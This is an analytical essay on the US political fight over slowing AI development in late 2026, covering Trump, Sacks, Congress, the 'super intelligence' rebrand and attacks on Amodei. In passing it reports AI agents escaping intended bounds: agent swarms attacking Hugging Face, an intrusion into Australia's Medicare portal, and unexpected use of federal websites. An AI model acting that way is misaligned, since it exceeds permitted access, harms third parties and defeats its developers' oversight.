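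The length proves little about how frightened anyone at Anthropic is, because companies have to disclose the risks they know of and their lawyers have good reason to list too many. Mowshowitz read the document closely and came away with nearly the opposite impression to the one the headlines gave. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

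He also found two statements directly relevant to the essay. Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators even if other companies do not, but it will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. Its business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

In September Amodei had questioned whether developers should pursue that process at all. That is hard to reconcile with telling investors that Anthropic will fail without it, unless one assumes that competitors will go ahead regardless, as Amodei does when he argues for coordination. Together, the two statements leave little doubt that Anthropic will go ahead too if coordination fails.

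The advertising theory does not fit Coxon well. He gave a harsher warning than Amodei and had given up his Anthropic shares two months before the first of them would have vested. He told Mills he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which his accusations could only hurt. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence would also be strange advertising. It seems more likely that people at Anthropic believe the warnings and that the company also profits from them.

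Going public might affect Anthropic's behaviour less than Karpf fears, because the founders will keep control through a special class of shares. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Outside shareholders could not easily force the founders to speed up, but nobody else could easily force them to slow down either. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not one built to oversee AI safety.

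### Those who wanted more

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, went through the employees' letter clause by clause and found it evasive. The signatories began by saying that AI could create a far better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts were really arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

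The comparison works as a complaint about tone, but as a guide to policy it leaves out competition. A city can close a bridge without worrying that a rival will use it first. The signatories were asking for help with the problem of competition.

Soares also objected to the remedies. The signatories wanted time to "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", but he thought these would be useless against machines that were improving themselves beyond human intelligence. Anthropic's own sandbox tests show that plain instructions and automatic checks work quite well on current models, but they cannot show whether such measures would work on much more capable ones, so his objection stands for those systems. He recommends not building them, and more time would help to arrange that too.

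Mowshowitz shared some of Soares's frustration but thought the vagueness was deliberate and right. A blunter letter would have had fewer signatures, and fewer from senior people. Later events support his view. The employees had asked only for the means to slow down, but within seven weeks Amodei called for an actual slowdown and three rival executives agreed. The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's post contributed, but the executives could take this position more easily because many of their own senior researchers had already signed.

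Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most far-reaching proposal. Their bill, introduced in early September, would make companies pause the development of models until a new regulator had written rules, and would bar them from ever building superintelligence. This would address Karpf's complaint, because the companies would have no say in the limits. No laboratory would have to stop before its American rivals, since all of them would stop on the same day. But the bill would not cover laboratories in other countries, and the permanent ban would be hard to enforce without a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply to a model before its training was finished.

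## Why did Trump refuse to slow AI development?

Trump could veto the Sanders–Casar bill if Congress passed it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. On 13 and 14 September he rejected much milder ideas in remarks to reporters, two social-media posts and a telephone call.

### What he said

On Sunday 13 September, while Trump was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he answered that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" on the technology, without naming any, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that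 won't happen".

Trump did not identify the "negative" forces. The latest warnings had come from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and from Jacob Coxon. Coxon claimed that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (AFP, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026), Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction on the Thursday, as he left Dallas, so his view was not a reaction to Amodei's essay.

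Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* that by early Monday, American time, Trump had also said AI would bring "more good than bad". Amodei would probably agree, but he worries that the harm could be very large and hard to reverse, and a favourable balance overall would not remove that risk.

Later that morning Trump posted on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) reproduces the post, in which he mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel" and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. This was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against safety rules, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026).

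In a second post that day, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He repeated the hoax claim by phone to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Garekar quotes him as saying that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world".

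The conspiracy is hard to believe, since its members would have to include Musk, Altman and more than a thousand employees of companies that cannot work without data centres. Trump also conflated the dispute over data centres with the one over rogue agents. Superville and Tang describe Americans of both parties who object to data centres because of their effects on farmland, water and electricity bills. These people may have no opinion about rogue agents.

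Trump also did not consistently treat the danger as a hoax. In his post about the strong president, he boasted that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing "potentially bad" things. Perhaps he thought that some dangers were real but the government could handle them case by case, and that only the talk of AI taking over was invented.

### The case for carrying on

Trump argued mostly in slogans, but there is a serious case behind them, and it begins with China. If American laboratories slow down, they will certainly lose progress right away, while the benefit depends on whether developers in China, whom no American official can inspect, slow down as well. If the danger is as great as Amodei says, it matters even more who builds the most powerful systems first, and by restraining its own companies Washington might only ensure that somebody less careful gets there first. House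 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, made the simplest version of this argument on 15 September, when he said that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. Amodei accepts much of this argument, which is why he tied the length of his proposed slowdown to the size of the American lead.

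Trump did not explain how winning would help with the risks. One possible explanation is that the country with the best models can use them to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before a rival's models exploit them. It can also slow down later, from a safer position.

Trump's economic argument is that AI and data centres will be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". If he is right, every year of delay means less growth and medical progress, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. As an example, he complained that Google wanted to build a huge plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. That is a good reason to issue permits faster, but it has no bearing on whether an outsider should test a model before its developer uses it to build the next one.

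Trump preferred his existing powers to new regulation. Even Amodei had thought binding rules premature until June. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump wrote. He had used some of that power in June to ban two Anthropic models. Existing powers may deal with surprises better than a statute that takes years to negotiate, because a president can use them within days.

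This makes the boast about a strong president less silly than it sounds. But a president's discretion protects the public only if he takes the danger seriously, and Trump was calling it a hoax. A federal judge had also found part of his February action against Anthropic unconstitutional. The June ban left a gap too, since it applied to models that Anthropic had already launched. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on offering it to customers would not have stopped them.

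### Sacks's argument

In a post on X on 13 September, David Sacks made the most complete case against new rules. He had stopped being the White House AI czar in March but still chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

He began by telling the two companies that they were the frontier. "The easiest way not to build superintelligence," he wrote, "is for you to agree not to build it." He said they should slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and that he would support the decision. He argued that they did not need an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He also argued that they did not need a government approval process that would supersede product liability law, which lets people sue manufacturers for harm their products cause.

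Sacks emphasizes liability because he thinks it already serves the purpose of regulation. In his view, a developer whose model enables a very damaging cyberattack faces enormous claims, so caution is in its own interest, and the market adds to the pressure. He therefore told the companies to stop presenting a slowdown as purely altruistic. He concluded that they wanted Washington to protect them from newer competitors. He also questioned the independence of METR, the group most likely to serve as one of Amodei's embedded evaluators.

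Relying on liability has considerable advantages. It applies to every American developer, so a cautious firm does not have to wait for its rivals to promise anything. Courts judge harm that has already occurred, so nobody has to predict which tests will matter. Victims could end up worse off than they are now if a regulator's approval became a defence in court, but approval need not have that effect. Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, and families still sue manufacturers when aircraft it certified crash.

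Sacks and Trump explained the companies' motives in ways that are hard to reconcile. Trump said that regulation could drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas Sacks thought it would entrench them. Both could be right if mild rules protect large firms and harsh ones ruin them. In that case the companies must expect mild rules, which is a fair thing to suspect of any industry that helps write its own. Taken alone, though, Trump's claim weakens his case, because executives who ask for rules that could bankrupt them are probably frightened of something.

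Constantin notes that Europe has also chosen liability. From 9 December 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove the maker was careless. The comparison supports only half of Sacks's argument, because Europe applies liability alongside the AI Act rather than in place of it.

### A company that slows down alone

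The day before Sacks posted, Amodei wrote that one company acting alone would not be enough, as Garekar notes. Its rivals could carry on and take its customers and staff, and the danger would then arrive at nearly the same time from a less cautious developer.

Sacks's wording partly supports this point, since he told the companies "to agree" not to build superintelligence. If he meant that each should decide separately, the first to do so would be at a disadvantage. If he meant a joint commitment, such an agreement between competitors may need the antitrust exemption he told them to stop requesting.

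Liability could solve the problem only if a company expects slowing down to save it more in damages than it costs in lost business. In an invented example, a company that slows down alone loses $20 billion in business, but its agents become five percentage points less likely to cause a $500 billion attack.

expected harm avoided = 0.05 × $500 billion = $25 billion

A company would slow down if it had to pay for all the harm, but it can't pay more than it has. If paying $150 billion would bankrupt the company, slowing down saves it only 0.05 × $150 billion, or $7.5 billion, in expected damages, so it does better by carrying on. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent for the very large disasters that Amodei fears, though it probably works well for ordinary break-ins.

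Even for those, someone has to know whom to sue. Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal only because OpenAI eventually sent an email. Product liability also fits awkwardly when the agent is a research model under test, which is not for sale, and the victim, like Hugging Face, is not a customer. Other kinds of lawsuit may cover such cases, but Sacks's argument rested on product liability.

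The companies' conduct since then partly supports both sides. A week after Sacks's post, OpenAI paused its most advanced training without asking anyone's permission, as Sacks had said it could. But Anthropic made most of Amodei's steps conditional on the whole industry taking them. Companies do slow down alone, but so far only for days or weeks, usually after something has gone wrong, which is much less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds that nobody seems willing to slow the race.

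### How far ahead is America?

As he left the White House on Saturday 26 September, Trump said that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would not slow down. These claims are in tension, because a country that is far ahead can slow down for a few months and still be ahead.

A defender could reply that leads in AI compound. If today's best models help to build tomorrow's, a short delay now might greatly shrink a country's lead later, so it should never give up any of its advantage. This is reasonable, but anyone who argues it has accepted that AI is beginning to improve itself, which is what frightened Amodei. Similarly, the slogan "whoever wins AI wins" makes sense only if AI will be powerful enough to decide a contest between great powers, and it is strange to believe that while calling the fear of losing control of AI a hoax.

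The size of the American lead over China depends on what is measured. In January 2026 Amodei put China several years behind in making advanced chips, though he was arguing for export controls and so had a reason to stress how much chips mattered. A lead in chips gives American laboratories more computing power for experiments, training and serving customers. But Chinese developers can read published research, learn from the behaviour of American models and get more out of the chips they have, so China is probably much less far behind in models than in chipmaking.

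Trump's case is therefore strongest if Chinese models are only a few months behind, which is not what he claimed. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, is on Trump's side of the argument but does not share his confidence. He told NPR that the Chinese government treats AI as "an existential race to win" and that America is not treating it as seriously.

### The talks with Xi Jinping

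An agreement with Beijing could in principle remove the objection about China, and Trump had an early chance to seek one. Xi was due in Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, and AI was expected to be on the agenda. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) said before the visit that each country saw the other as the problem.

In his "hoax" post, Trump had claimed that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and said that AI should stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After that, Trump could no longer cite Xi's indifference as a reason to resist curbs, though Xi may have meant less than he said. A leader can recommend safeguards to a rival and still push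 his own laboratories forward, and Beijing had already denounced Amodei's plan as a bid for American hegemony.

At the summit, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and settled on a new name for the technology. Two days later, Trump seemed to rule out further cooperation. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, adding that a country in the lead does not open up its work to the other side. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, also says that he compared fears about AI to warnings about global warming. He held to this position into October, despite the progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

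His reason is a good one for not sharing the designs of American models, but a poor one for refusing to cooperate on safety, because much of that cooperation would reveal no designs. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 without sharing missile designs. Washington and Beijing could similarly warn each other about an escaped swarm of AI agents, or agree not to treat one as a deliberate attack. The channel might serve that purpose, so Trump's actions at the summit were more cooperative than his remarks afterwards. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described a risk that both countries share while they continue to compete.

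He moved a little in November. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on the 19th, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi again called for coordination between the two countries, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Within a day, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported him saying that both men wanted to cooperate on safety rules. Both statements can be true if he opposes worldwide regulation but would accept a bargain with Xi. Even so, wanting to work together on rules is very different from "I would rather not integrate".

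### Congress in mid-September

Congress returned from its recess on 14 September to urgent warnings and little agreement about whether Washington should intervene at all, as eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) put it. It was not short of bills. Four proposals had sponsors from both parties:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Position in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
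| Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; override state laws on AI development for three years | Released earlier in the year; some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the override |
| Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control | Sponsors pressing Senate leaders for a vote |
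| Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Lieu seeking support |
| Sens. John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Build on their earlier bill about AI innovation and accountability | Text not yet public |

None of these would have limited the pace of development. Only the Sanders–Casar bill would have made companies stop. Passing all four would have given Amodei something closer to the testing regime he proposed in June than to the slowdown he wanted in September.

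The summer's incidents helped the sponsors. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that agent swarms had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reported. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties, whose leaders disagreed. Johnson agreed with Sacks that the companies could regulate themselves. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive congressional action immediately", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

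Both parties were divided. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then make law. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke in favour of AI restrictions at the same Washington event as Sanders. Roll Call found that Republican senators barely discussed the subject at their policy lunch on 15 September. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not think any proposal was ready for a vote.

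The hardest dispute was over pre-emption, which would let a federal law override state laws. The Trump administration wanted it, and companies dislike satisfying fifty sets of rules. Many Democrats opposed it, as did Republicans who defend states' rights, because states such as California and New York had passed safety laws while Congress had passed none. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, would not accept pre-emption in exchange for a weak federal standard. The sponsors would lose the support of the industry and many Republicans if they dropped pre-emption, but keeping it would require federal rules strong enough to satisfy Cantwell, which Trump opposed.

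The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the November election, and Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards. Jeffries spoke of acting immediately, but NPR judged that the party seemed ready to wait because it expected to control at least one chamber in January and could then write a stronger law. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by 28 September the only measure with a plausible chance before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

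Johnson and Trump planned to bring AI leaders to the White House instead. On 15 September Johnson told reporters that the two "are summoning" them, possibly within a week. The executives came two weeks later.

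## How did the administration try to change the conversation about AI?

While Congress argued, the administration tried to change how Americans thought and talked about AI. Officials and outside allies blamed the warnings on a philosophical movement, Trump gave the technology a new name, and he and several executives promoted its benefits. Two days before the White House meeting, Trump had dinner with Amodei, whom his allies had spent the week attacking.

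### An unpopular technology before an election

On 3 November Americans would elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and Trump's party controlled both chambers. Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump's advisers had warned that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans. Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley also feared the backlash would hold back the technology. Lawler wrote on 1 October that polls suggested most Americans agreed with Trump that AI was no hoax, and that this was why they were so worried, but he gave no figures for that worry.

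Data centres were the most immediate problem for candidates, because people living near them could vote. Lawler found that opposition to them was hurting some congressional candidates as well as fast-growing AI firms. The local coalitions included people from both parties, so Republicans could not dismiss them as Democrats.

People had other reasons to dislike AI. Younger workers were anxious about their careers, and people inside AI companies kept warning of catastrophe. These concerns call for different responses, since a law on safety testing, for instance, would not help a graduate who cannot find a first job.

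Trump had refused new rules, so he had to rely on persuasion to answer the fear of rogue agents. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, hoped to tell him in person that modest rules were another option. Gates argued that the dangers were real and that safety measures would not significantly hinder the industry's growth, according to Kitson (2026), in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*.

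### Blaming effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to do the most good. Its supporters fund and work on causes such as global poverty and animal welfare, and some prioritize the risks of AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, a prominent advocate of animal rights, is closely associated with it. Few voters had heard of the movement before September.

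Senior administration officials began by attacking effective altruism in the week of 14 September, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Trump was meanwhile making the dispute personal, according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*. On 17 September, Gold (2026) revealed in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was running its own meme campaign, which cast effective altruists as the enemy.

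The best-known document in the campaign, a memo on effective altruism, came from outside the government. It began to circulate in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. The adviser wrote it with Trump in mind, so it was partly an attempt to influence the president, who had already called the warnings a hoax. Most voters could learn of it only through the press.

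The adviser accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to a debate among effective altruists about whether the animals are conscious. In the memo, the adviser also brought up abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, who had been one of the movement's best-known donors. Curi and Caputo point out that the adviser did not directly tie abortion, veganism or digital minds to Amodei.

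The adviser claimed that Amodei was one of the people who "built the network". The memo also names his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. The adviser called these connections "The Anthropic knot".

Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member of the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps write the principles that guide Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo say the company is working to distance itself from the movement.

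Both sides could be telling the truth. People can share a movement's concerns and be related to some of its leading figures without considering themselves part of it. Anthropic also has good reason to play down the connection now that it is a political liability. But the memo's evidence, at least as Curi and Caputo describe it, is largely about whom Amodei knows. That is a weak basis for calling him a founder of the movement, and it has no bearing on whether his warnings are true.

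The same facts could support a better argument. If one small network pays for much of the research on AI risk, supplies many of the outside testers and advises the politicians, then a hundred warnings may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. That would be a good reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, and there was plenty. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, a British government institute recorded the violations in its own tests, and the Australian government confirmed the weakness in its Medicare portal. People outside the effective altruism movement were worried too, including Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, who both wanted restrictions on AI.

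*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. Effective altruism also has opponents on the left. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that its beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous, and dismissed its views on AI safety. The donor had invested in an AI company, so this opinion was not disinterested either.

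The campaign's political weakness was that it could at most discredit the people who warned of catastrophe. It offered nothing to people who objected to a data centre or feared for their jobs, since their concerns had not come from philosophers.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump first suggested renaming AI on Truth Social in the days before 22 September. He posted several polls asking his followers what to call it, and "superior intelligence" won at least one, Walker reports.

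In his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, the president announced that all United States documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he hoped other countries would do the same. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". He promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control it.

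Trump made the change official a week later with an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes its main provisions. Every executive department and agency must replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in:

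- official correspondence and public communications
- websites
- reports and policy documents
- other documents that are not statutes

The reason given in the order is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". A president cannot rewrite statutes by order, so Trump called on Congress to put the new term into law, according to Basu. He also gave his science adviser 60 days, or until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Existing legal definitions stayed as they were for the time being, notes the lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

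Until there is a new definition, the order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition does not mention how capable the system must be, so a program that recommends films would seem to qualify.

AI researchers already used the word "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Walker could not establish whether Trump meant that, and the White House did not immediately answer her question.

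The double meaning confuses the debate about safety. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which to researchers means a kind of machine that does not yet exist, but a voter who learned the word from the government could think the bill bans the software in a phone. The new usage also makes the most serious warnings harder to state, because "we may soon build superintelligence" sounds odd when official documents use the word for something everybody already has. This confusion would help the administration's side of the argument, though nothing in the published reports suggests that anyone in the White House planned it.

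The name could also work against Trump. According to Lawler, it is supposed to suggest the technology's promise without the negative associations of "AI". But calling the technology "super" may not reassure people who are afraid of losing control of it. Trump wanted the public to believe that the technology was immensely powerful and that its dangers were invented, and the first belief makes the second harder to hold. On 29 September he said of the new name, "That's not a hoax, in fact it's the exact opposite." By 4 December he was adding a caveat. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said, in remarks that Giella quotes. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

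### Who uses the new name

Giella found that most officials complied, but unevenly. Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"* that on 8 October Trump called anyone who still said "AI" "THE ENEMY!" while the White House was still using the term. The White House's web page for the order has included "Lead the World in AI" as a priority in its menu.

In December the State Department described one of its programmes as a flagship effort on Super Intelligence at the top of a web page, but used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced research awards for Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations.

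Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, responded with his own order, dated 30 September, under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the "kill switch" bill, said in early December that Congress would not adopt "SI" either, except for a frontier language model that had reached or was close to superintelligence in the older sense.

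The companies were more polite about the new name. At the White House some executives went on saying "AI", but Musk caught himself and switched to "SI". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had long used "superintelligence" in his company's branding. No company would comment on the record. Some of their representatives told Lawler privately that they would say "SI" with the president and the federal government, while others doubted that the name would spread any further. One source compared it to the Gulf of Mexico, which many oil executives began calling the Gulf of America after Trump renamed it. Using the president's preferred term is an easy courtesy for a company that sells to the government, so it is weak evidence of what the company thinks.

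The public was not persuaded at first. In a YouGov poll taken the week of the order, 53 per cent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

### The optimistic message

Basu summarised the terms of the White House meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump began projecting optimism that morning, before the executives signed anything, by launching America.gov, a website that uses AI to direct people to federal services. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Musk and Huang were due to launch it with him. Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution.

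America.gov was probably the most sensible idea in the effort. Most people see the downsides of AI in specific things, such as a building site or a cancelled job advertisement, while its benefits are spread thinly or lie in the future. A website that finds the right federal form in a minute is a benefit anyone can try. But people who get a wrong answer about their taxes or pension will blame both the government and AI. The site also came at an awkward time, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had been using federal websites in ways the company had not expected.

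Trump defended data centres with both an offer and an insult. TechSpot reported that he told reporters rich and clever companies would be making "massive contributions to communities", then said the only reason to oppose the buildings was to "end up being backwards and poor". He had earlier told protesters that they were making a mistake. The offer at least addressed the actual complaint, since people who live beside a data centre bear much of the burden, but it would have been more convincing with specific amounts or a way to hold the companies to it.

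Two chief executives, Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, were also trying to build a more positive message about AI that would win over ordinary people, according to Curi and Caputo. Huang took up Trump's vocabulary more eagerly than anyone else. He began calling data centres "super intelligence factories", and when he slipped and said "AI" on a panel at the White House, he corrected himself and promised, "I am going to get good at this." The word "factory" suggests jobs, although a finished data centre usually employs far fewer people than a factory of the same size. Huang has more to gain than most, because his company's chips fill these buildings.

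Two weeks earlier, Nadella had indicated agreement with Amodei's call to slow down. An executive can, like Amodei, believe in AI's benefits and still think the industry is moving too fast to secure them safely. Trump, however, treated enthusiasm and caution as opposites.

Huang came closest to combining the two at the White House. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said. "Safety is how trust is earned." This was a small concession, because he had called the risks overblown. Zuckerberg said the companies had created the accord to assure Americans that their technology was trustworthy. By that account, the accord was partly public relations, but it still had some value because a company that promises safety in public can be embarrassed when it falls short.

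### From "too weird" to dinner

Amodei was an easy person for Trump's allies to campaign against. Curi and Caputo report that much of the White House staff comes from Florida, and that they and their allies saw Anthropic as a company of Biden-era liberals and strange Californians. Months before September, some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, but White House officials advised against it. One senior official told the reporters that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

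In September Trump overruled that advice. Altman, Pichai and other technology executives attended a White House state dinner in the week of 21 September, but Amodei missed it because of a scheduling conflict. Trump then personally invited him to a private dinner, according to a source quoted by Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump*. It would be their first one-on-one meeting.

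On Sunday 27 September, hours before the dinner, Curi (2026) reported in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* that Amodei's opponents were circulating a second document to the White House in another attempt to influence the president. It was not an internal White House paper, and nobody has established who wrote it. Its writers accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties". They presented his quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude as proof that he did not trust the president.

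They also imitated the way Trump writes online. They accused Amodei of predicting that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear as early as 2026, and added, "WRONG!" But in January Amodei had given a range of one to five years, most of which has yet to pass. Unlike the earlier memo, which discussed ideas, the brief was about loyalty, and it gave Trump no reason to think that AI agents were safe.

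Trump had dinner with Amodei as planned. That weekend, at the Presidents Cup golf tournament near Chicago, he told reporters that the two would talk about slowing down, and added, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win.'" When he landed at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland on Sunday evening, he said that they would eat at 10 p.m., according to ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026). Constantin reported the next day that Semafor had confirmed the dinner took place, and CBS News also covered it in *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

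Neither Constantin nor Kitson describes what Trump and Amodei said to each other at the dinner. Kitson writes that Trump continued to oppose a slowdown despite the meeting, but the remarks Kitson cites come from the golf tournament, before the dinner, so they cannot show whether Amodei changed Trump's mind. Trump's later behaviour is better evidence. He kept promoting the technology in the same terms, and in October he was still rejecting calls to work with China on safety.

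At the tournament, Trump told Fox News that the United States was about 18 months ahead of China. By Amodei's reasoning, a lead that long would let American companies take an extra year and still be six months ahead. Trump concluded instead that he should protect the whole lead. It is not known whether Amodei made this argument to him.

Trump and Amodei both had practical reasons to meet. "The WH is trying to get everyone seated at the table," a source told Curi. Anthropic is one of the few companies at the frontier, and an industry agreement would have looked weak without Amodei, who had started the argument. With him there, Trump could present the accord as proof that a divided industry could govern itself. Amodei got access to a president who highly values personal relationships. The meeting came two days after a court defeat over the Pentagon's blacklisting and a month before Anthropic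 filed its prospectus. On Tuesday, Amodei joined the other executives at the White House and signed the accord.

The invitation also shows that the campaign was loosely organised. Officials had attacked effective altruism, an outside adviser had put Amodei at the centre of it, and unknown opponents had tried to spoil the dinner, all while the president was inviting Amodei to eat with him. The president was the intended reader of both documents, but the attacks seem to have had little effect on him, at least when he wanted something from Amodei.

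### Whether opinion changed

There is no good evidence that any of this changed what Americans think about AI. The YouGov poll measured which name people preferred in the week Trump signed the order, not whether the new name made anyone less worried. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half the same questions about "super intelligence".

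The effect of the memes, the attacks on effective altruism and the optimistic speeches would be harder to measure, even with a good series of polls. In the last ten days of September, Americans also learned that OpenAI's agents had exposed users' pictures, that the company had stopped training its best models, and that its executives had overruled employees who wanted better monitoring. If worry rose or fell that month, nobody could say with confidence how much of the change came from the White House. The November election results are no better as a test, because people also voted on the war with Iran and the cost of living.

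Coverage from later in the year suggests that the argument continued much as before. Giella reports that in the first week of December, Senator Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and again called on Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used "superintelligence" in its older sense when he warned that people could hardly expect to keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. Wang is an industry insider whose company signed the accord and had used the word in its branding long before Trump did.

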